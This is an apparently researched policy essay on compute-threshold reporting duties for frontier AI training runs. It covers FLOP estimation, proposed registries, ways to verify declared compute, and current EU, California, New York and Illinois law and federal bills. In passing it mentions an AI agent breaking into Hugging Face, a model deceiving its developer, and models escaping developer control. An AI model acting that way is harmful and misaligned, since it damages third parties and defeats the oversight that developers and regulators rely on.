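Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best available trigger for a report. Developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it without learning how the model works. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but compute is only loosely related to danger. Heim and Koessler would therefore use it only to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide what safety measures they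 need.

A developer can estimate the compute from the design of the model. Training data consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

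At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 10¹² parameters (a trillion) on 2 × 10¹³ tokens (20 trillion) takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

The other method starts from the hardware:

**FLOP = chips × top speed of each chip × seconds × share of top speed achieved**

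Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and training usually achieves 20% to 60% of that. At 40%, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and 50,000 chips do 2 × 10¹⁹. The example run would take them 6 million seconds, or about 69 days.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. They estimate that a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million. At that rate, the example run would cost about $84 million, and it would be hard to spend that much without leaving invoices.

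### What should trigger a report?

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives an early and detailed design for a disclosure-first regime. It proposes that each country keep a register of its most powerful models. A developer would have to register a qualifying model before releasing it to the public, but would not need a licence or have to pass any test.

The thresholds sit just above the models that existed at the start of 2024. A model would qualify if its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP or 10¹⁴ tokens, or if it had at least 10¹² active parameters. The compute threshold would fall to 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on data about high-risk subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The example model would qualify by both its compute and its parameters.

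The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU (2026)* compares proposals for international agreements, including three that would monitor or license runs starting at 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP. A low threshold covers more of the dangerous models but also many harmless ones. Erben and colleagues wanted officials to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year.

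The law also has to define which computation counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. When they wrote, later stages typically added about 1% to total computation, and other companies often repeated those stages on the finished model. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, except what meets set criteria for exclusion. The difference matters more now that developers use more computation in the later stages.

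*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists cases where it is harder to decide how much computation counts toward the threshold, such as when a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, or when one model writes the training data for another. Each decision could move a model across the threshold, and American states might decide differently.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these questions by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. They argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology and is easier for legislators to follow. Regulating companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method.

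Their approach makes failures to report easier to detect, because a large company's spending passes through its accounts and its auditors. But it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a powerful model. It also identifies which companies to watch but not when they begin a new run, so the law would still have to say which activities they must report. California combines the two triggers, applying its strictest duties to developers that have both trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and earned more than $500 million in a year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

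### Who reports, and when?

The developer knows most about a run, but a cloud provider often has less reason to hide it. Cloud providers could report large customers much as banks report large cash deposits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached the threshold. Providers would not need to look at the customer's data or code.

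Reporting by cloud providers works less well when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as the provider, so a duty on providers alone would miss some of the largest runs. If developers also had to report, officials could compare two accounts of each rented run.

Erben and colleagues set out six points at which a developer could give notice:

| Point in the project | What the developer knows | Drawback of reporting then |
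|---|---|---|
| Planning the hardware, 3–12 months before training | A rough design and how many chips it will have | Plans are very uncertain |
| Designing the model, 1–3 months before | Rough number of parameters and amount of data | The compute estimate is still uncertain |
| Small test runs, 2–6 weeks before | A tested design | The method may still change |
| Committing the chips, up to 2 weeks before | The final plan | Officials have little time to prepare |
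| First day of training | How fast the chips are really working | The developer has committed the money |
| End of training, usually 2–6 months later | The final total | It is too late to prevent anything |

They prefer the fourth point, when the estimate is reliable but most of the computation has not begun. The developer would send more detail after training and again when the model was finished. Early notice also makes a failure to report easier to prove. If inspectors find 50,000 chips three weeks into an unreported run, the developer can't say it was going to report later.

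McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model only before its public release. This would make the entries more accurate and reduce paperwork, since developers abandon many models before release. But a company could train a powerful model and use it privately, for instance to trade on financial markets, without telling the government. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that a model could also cause harm before release if somebody stole it or its developer lost control of it during testing. They thought governments should eventually ask for earlier reports but did not yet have the staff to handle them.

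### What goes in the report, and who reads it?

Developers would give the registry their contact details, the model's size and general design, and the hardware, compute and data used. They would also describe their security, report the results of any safety tests they had run, and check their entries twice a year. A new version of a registered model would need a full entry only if it was substantially bigger, for example by 20%. If the example model were already registered, that would mean more than 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

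Erben and colleagues want the report to give officials enough detail to repeat the calculation. It would list the number and type of chips, the share of their top speed the developer expects to achieve, and the planned length of the run.

Other proposals go beyond compute. In October 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such disclosures could warn officials that progress was about to speed up, which a count of chips would not show. Inspectors can count chips, but these disclosures would be harder to check because a company has a lot of room in how it describes its own research, much as a bribe payer could write "consulting" on a form.

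McKernon and colleagues would keep the register confidential. Competitors could learn from a published entry how a model was made, and criminals what it could do. A developer might also cut corners on safety if it saw that a rival was ahead. The public could look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model.

That lookup is central to how they would enforce the law. Businesses would have to check that any qualifying model they used was on the register, and would face fines if they didn't. A developer that didn't register a model would therefore lose customers even if no official was investigating it. But customers usually can't tell how much compute went into a model, so they can't tell whether it should be on the register. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give a guarantee in the contract, but customers would then be relying on the company that has a reason to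 lie. The rule also has no effect on models that a developer keeps for itself.

### Penalties for silence and for false reports

The registry's other sanction would be a fine, either a daily sum or a percentage of the developer's annual sales. McKernon and colleagues mention European data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4%. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in sales could pay $400 million. A start-up that had raised $1 billion but sold nothing would pay nothing under a percentage fine, so the law would also need a minimum fine.

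The fine would depend on how serious and frequent the violations were. A deliberate lie should probably carry a heavier penalty than a failure to report, as it would have under President Ford's bill. But an honest developer can easily get its estimate wrong by 20% or 30% before training begins. If the law punished such mistakes heavily, developers would have a reason to delay their reports or say as little as possible. The heavier penalty should therefore apply only to people who knew the figures were false or failed to correct them after training.

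### Checking a declared amount

Erben and colleagues divide verification into two problems, since a developer may report a run but understate its size, or not report it at all.

For a reported run, officials can start by comparing the estimate based on parameters with the one based on hardware. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence of a violation. European regulators could make this comparison with their existing powers. But the developer supplies both figures and could invent two that match. Electricity records and cloud bills provide an independent check.

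Small lies are hard to catch this way. Suppose a developer reports the example run as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. This is 25% too low, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The regime could require reports from a lower level, such as 5 × 10²⁵, so that a developer near the main threshold still has to file records that an inspector can examine.

Officials could also look for models that perform much better than their reported compute would suggest. This is easy because it requires no secret information, but a company with better methods than its rivals would look guilty, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions rather than evidence of a lie.

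A more reliable check is to repeat some of the work. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and an inspector reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the results match the saved copies. The inspector does not need to repeat much. If 5% of the recorded stretches were false, and rerunning a false stretch always exposed it, a random sample of 60 would expose at least one about 95% of the time.

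The inspector would need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the work would have to be done in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They were considering rival governments, and a national regulator overseeing a company under its own laws should find it easier, though it would still have to convince the company that nothing would leak.

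### Showing that no run went undeclared

Proving that no undisclosed training run took place is harder. Officials first need to know who has enough chips for one. They could require chip makers to report large sales, cloud providers to identify large customers, and owners of big data centres to register them. Satellite images and electricity use could reveal unregistered sites. Few companies own enough chips for the largest runs, which makes monitoring easier. But about three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so European officials would need help from other governments.

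Once officials know where the chips are, they can check how the chips have been used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* calls this compute accounting. The operator declares all its work, and an inspector checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing that took place. If the unexplained computing is too little for a large training run, no undeclared large run can have taken place on those chips.

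For example, an operator with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. The example run would need about 83 million. If the operator can account for 95% of the total, the remaining 44 million chip-hours are enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is too little for a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP but enough for one of 10²⁵. To rule out the smaller run, the operator would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours, so a lower reporting threshold requires much more complete records.

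Compute accounting also covers businesses that have nothing to do with AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* gives the example of a company that uses a large number of AI chips for scientific simulations. Special hardware, which does not exist yet, could issue a receipt for each job. Together, the receipts would show that the company had trained no AI models, without revealing what it was simulating.

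Ansari rated how close many of these methods are to being usable. The table combines his ratings with Scher and Thiergart's assessment, which covers the last two rows.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How much compute a customer has used | Usable now | Leaves out companies' own data centres |
| Software that recognises training | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Little evidence that it works on people trying to fool it |
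| Customer identity checks | Who is renting large amounts of compute | Near term | Providers and countries must share information |
| Power monitoring | Where large computing sites are | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from climate modelling |
| Meters on the chips | How many FLOP each chip has performed | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |
| Partial re-running | Whether the developer's records are true | Needs a trusted data centre | Exposes code and data |
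| Accounting for chip-hours | Whether there was room for a hidden run | Chip counts possible now, reliable versions years away | Nearly all the work must be verified |

The software in the second row was 95% accurate at recognising AI training in tests on ten kinds of model. It could still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each group, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Officials could discard most false alarms by ignoring small jobs. Ansari found no published figures for how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

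Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. In April 2026 he found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

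Dispersed hardware makes all these checks less reliable. Inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology, since they can already count chips and install cameras. Employees can also report what their company has left out of its disclosures. A large run involves many engineers, so it is harder to keep secret than a bribe between two people. But legal protection has often done little to help whistleblowers in other industries.

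### Is silence easier to detect than danger?

As with bribery, a reporting duty has the advantage over a ban only if failure to report is easier to detect than the banned conduct. For AI, this depends on what the ban would cover. If the law banned training dangerous models, prosecutors would have to prove that a model was dangerous and perhaps that its developer should have known. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Under a reporting duty, prosecutors would need to prove only that the developer knowingly carried out a run above the threshold and didn't report it. Chip and electricity records are much better evidence of such a run than of danger.

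The advantage disappears if the ban is also based on size. Whether the law bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP or only requires people to report them, prosecutors have to prove that a run exceeded that threshold. The reports would still help investigators, because every declared run accounts for some of the chip-hours they would otherwise have to examine.

Detection also has to be likely enough to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose that reporting a run would cost a developer $30 million in delays, safety tests and leaked secrets, and that the fine for not reporting is $400 million. The developer is better off reporting if the chance of getting caught is above 7.5%. The chance is probably higher than that for a company that rents its chips from an American cloud provider and sells its model to the public, but it may not be for one that uses its own data centre in a country that does not cooperate and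 keeps the model to itself. Current detection methods are therefore good enough to make most commercial developers report, but not to find a determined and well-funded violator.

### Does compute pick out the right models?

Even perfect enforcement would not help much if the dangerous models were below the compute threshold. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy (2025)* found that researchers had not agreed on whether compute thresholds are useful. Some support them, some think compute is too poor a guide to risk, and others would combine it with other measures.

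The most obvious problem with a fixed compute threshold is that algorithms improve. *The Closing Window (2026)* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. Training a model as capable as the one in the example takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. A year later it would take 4 × 10²⁵ at the slowest estimated rate and 2 × 10²⁴ at the fastest, so a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it in either case.

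Erben and colleagues responded to this criticism by arguing that a threshold only has to identify the most advanced models, which had always used the most compute. European officials can also designate a smaller model as risky because of what it can do. But they first have to learn that the model exists, and its developer might not have had to report the training run.

New figures from Anthropic, a leading AI company, have weakened that reply. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were more advanced than any earlier model. IT之家, the Chinese technology site that reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, added that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. The higher threshold that Erben and colleagues proposed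 in 2025 would have missed most of these models. The regular reviews they also proposed might have corrected it, but only if officials had known how much compute the models used, which companies normally keep secret.

Some of a model's abilities come from what happens after pre-training, as Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed out about an OpenAI proposal to limit how well models predict text at the end of pre-training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of ability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

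This is a good argument against counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler suggested in 2024. But counting all training may not be enough. A user of the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) says McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning. If so, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed those models however the law defined training.

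A finished model can also do better with more computing time per question. *Beyond Training (2026)* found that existing thresholds all depend on training compute and that none creates a duty based on the compute used to run a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A company trigger deals with these cases better because it can require a developer to report how it uses its models as well as how it trains them.

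The duty to disclose could instead depend on tests of what a model can do. Such tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but a developer can run them only once a model exists, which is too late for advance notice. They would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would trigger the duty. By contrast, a company cannot avoid knowing roughly how much compute it has paid for. A regime could therefore require a short notice before any training run above a low compute threshold, then use test results to decide which developers must report more.

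Companies object mainly that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* describes a similar dispute over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Developers regard their choice of data as a "secret recipe" and fear that rivals could copy it. McCandlish likewise said that revealing Anthropic's compute would put the company at some competitive disadvantage, though he thought the matter too important to keep secret.

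The objection is strongest against public reports and reports that describe a model's design and data. The number of chips and the length of the run reveal less, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer to measure compute from the hardware. A confidential notice with only those figures would reveal few secrets. But officials need the number of parameters and tokens to check the figures by a second method, and they need the code to re-run part of the training.

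## What must AI developers disclose today, and what happens if they do not?

The European Union requires developers to notify it of very large AI models, often before training ends. California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish safety plans and report serious accidents. But a developer can carry out a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in any of those states without telling the authorities that it has begun.

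### The American rule that never took effect

The US federal government nearly required companies to report training runs. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also required companies to report their safety test results, how they protected their models from theft, and the location and computing power of any very large cluster they acquired.

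The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It would have required companies to report every quarter on the large training runs and computing clusters they planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Officials could have checked the reported runs against the reported hardware.

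Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that punishes a deliberate failure to supply information with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. President Ford's bill had set the same maximum for an individual who knowingly failed to file a report.

Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never adopted the rule. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that his administration replaced many of Biden's AI orders with ones meant to speed up development. The White House has since partly reversed course. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that it issued an order in June 2026 asking for early access to AI models.

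### Europe's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP knows in advance that it will cross the threshold, so it can't wait until the model is finished. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

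Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less risky than its size suggests. The Commission must publish a list of the models covered by these rules, but it keeps trade secrets confidential. The duty to notify the Commission applies to models for the European market, so a company that does not plan to release a model may argue that the duty does not apply.

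These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models and order changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

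A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Act therefore bans some uses of AI, but it only requires developers of large models to notify the Commission and manage the models' risks.

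### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a short report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. National Law Review reports that these larger companies must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally.

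A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

New York and Illinois use California's definition and copy most of its other rules, but they require incident reports within 72 hours. In all three states, most incidents count only if somebody is hurt. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A similar break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would probably count only if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a greater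 risk of catastrophe. Amendments to the California bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York's legislature also removed a ban from its RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm," according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties were also cut to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Congress did the reverse with foreign bribery in 1976, when Senator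 Proxmire dropped the reporting duty from his bill and kept the ban.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one of these models in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement. But the statement only has to identify the company, its owners, its offices and its contacts. The state will learn who is training large models, but not when they start a training run or how big it is. Illinois has the same requirement from the same date.

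Illinois goes further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which from 2028 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read passages that the developer removed from its published documents to protect trade secrets. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with any necessary redactions, within 30 days.

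Audits make false reports easier to catch, because someone other than the developer sees the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House 110 to 0. But CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes TechNet, an industry group, objecting that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. How subjective those determinations are will depend largely on what the developer has promised. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises to complete certain tests before releasing a model risks a fine if it releases the model early. That risk gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise little or write vaguely.

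The table compares the main rules for large developers. The penalties are civil, so nobody goes to prison for breaking these rules.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Notice of a large training run | Yes, once the developer knows it will cross the threshold | No | No | No |
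| Other disclosures | Technical documents and serious incidents | Safety framework, model reports, internal risks and incidents | California's list, plus owners and contacts | New York's list, plus yearly audits |
| Recipient | AI Office | Emergency services office and the public | Financial services department and the public | Emergency management agency, attorney general and the public |
| Confidential | Most technical documents | Incident reports and internal risk summaries | Same as California | Same as California, plus unredacted audits |
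| Maximum penalty for silence | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Maximum penalty for falsehood | Same as for silence | Same as for silence | Same as for silence | Same as for silence |
| AI activity forbidden | Some uses, but not large training runs | None | Operating without a disclosure statement | Operating without a disclosure statement |

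Unlike Ford's bill, none of the four sets a higher maximum penalty for lying than for silence. The states also excuse a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This protects developers who make honest mistakes, but prosecutors may have trouble proving that an optimistic risk assessment was unreasonable.

The 10²⁶ threshold also leaves out some of the most advanced models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below it, IT之家 reported in December. If so, the state laws would not have required a report on them, although Europe's threshold might have covered them.

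### Fines and revenue

The smallest company that the states treat as large has $500 million in annual revenue and takes in $1 million about every 17 hours. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or false. That comes to $365,000 a year, or a little over six hours of that company's revenue.

Such fines may be enough to make companies file paperwork that costs them little. New York's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. But the fines are much too small when disclosure is expensive. In the earlier example, reporting a run would cost a developer $30 million, so a $1 million fine could not make reporting worthwhile even if the authorities caught every violation. Fines for several violations could add up, but to pass $30 million the state would need to prove at least ten later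 violations at $3 million each, on top of the first.

The European fine is large enough to affect whether a developer reports. For a developer with $10 billion in worldwide sales, a 3% fine is $300 million, so reporting would be cheaper than staying silent if the chance of getting caught were above 10%. Losing access to the European market could cost the developer more than the fine.

The state penalties also don't cover developers with less than $500 million in revenue, even though these developers must publish model reports and report incidents. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and face no fine under these laws for hiding an accident. The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might need another law.

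A developer caught lying about a dangerous model might lose customers and staff as well as being fined. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies lost far more when they had deceived investors than when they had only paid bribes. But those companies lost their reputations after prosecutors had proved or settled a case, and a missing incident report might not alarm investors as much. All three states also protect employees who report violations, which makes lying riskier.

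### Enforcement so far

The European Commission first used its new investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent formal questions to developers, including some of the most advanced, about the safety and security of their models. It sent a separate set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself, and the Commission can fine companies for false or misleading answers.

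The second group was easy to find, since anyone can see that a company has not published a summary. A missing notice of a training run is much harder to spot because officials need other evidence that the run took place. News of even serious incidents can reach regulators late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

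Enforcing the Act against American companies is also politically risky. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to influence how the Act is enforced for years.

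California does not appear to have announced any penalties under SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The absence of cases could mean that developers are complying, or that nobody has found their violations.

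New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that failed to register. The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

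California and New York are considering stronger measures. In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Days later, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that raised the possibility of placing inspectors inside AI companies and having the government verify an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is also studying emergency shutdown requirements.

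### The bills in Congress

Two federal proposals would override parts of these state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. The bill grew out of a draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft required audits every six months and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, failing to disclose for 150 days could cost a developer $150 million, far more than any of the three states could fine it for one violation.

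Under Anthropic's rival draft, details of which Politico published on 16 October, outside evaluators would examine the largest developers and their models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's underlying proposal covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The research-budget test would cover a well-funded start-up that the state penalties do not.

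Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard for the government to stop a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, and show that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or property with over $1 billion in damage, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that this would leave out smaller disasters and other harms such as fraud.

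The FRONTIER Act would give the government a stronger emergency shutdown power than Anthropic's draft bill, and much more authority to write detailed rules. This comparison comes from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock thought Anthropic's draft gave auditors better access to information, and he saw a case for limiting the shutdown power if the President might use it against a company he disliked. Even the FRONTIER Act may let the government act only late, and Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

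The federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill would prevent every department except Commerce from suspending a model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from political retaliation, but officials would have to prove that a disaster was likely and near, and the company would hold much of the evidence. The evaluators' reports would help officials prove this.

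Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the company's draft bill was meant to let a court block models with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. He also promised to revise the draft so that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement.

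Like the state laws, both proposals rely mainly on safety plans, model reports and outside evaluation rather than notice of each training run. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined AI package.

### Compelled speech

Companies can also challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. The US Supreme Court has given states more room to compel speech in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee unless they won to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information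 about its own services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

The Court refused to apply that lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and its subject, abortion, was controversial.

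Lower courts have disagreed about how far *Zauderer* extends beyond advertising. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of a rule that made companies say whether their products had been "found to be DRC conflict free", meaning that they contained no minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges thought this forced companies to confess moral responsibility for a war. The rule came from the same 2010 law that requires oil and mining companies to publish their payments to governments.

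Two decisions from 2024 matter more for AI because they came from the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. To comply, companies would have had to express opinions on disputed political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. It suggested that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, because it objected mainly to the state using the reports to discourage lawful speech.

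Courts have also begun to hear challenges to AI laws. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election videos after the maker of an AI-generated parody of Kamala Harris sued. The law allowed parodies only with a label, which would have had to fill the screen. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the California law that requires summaries of training data. According to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, xAI argues that the law forces companies to reveal proprietary information and unconstitutionally compels speech.

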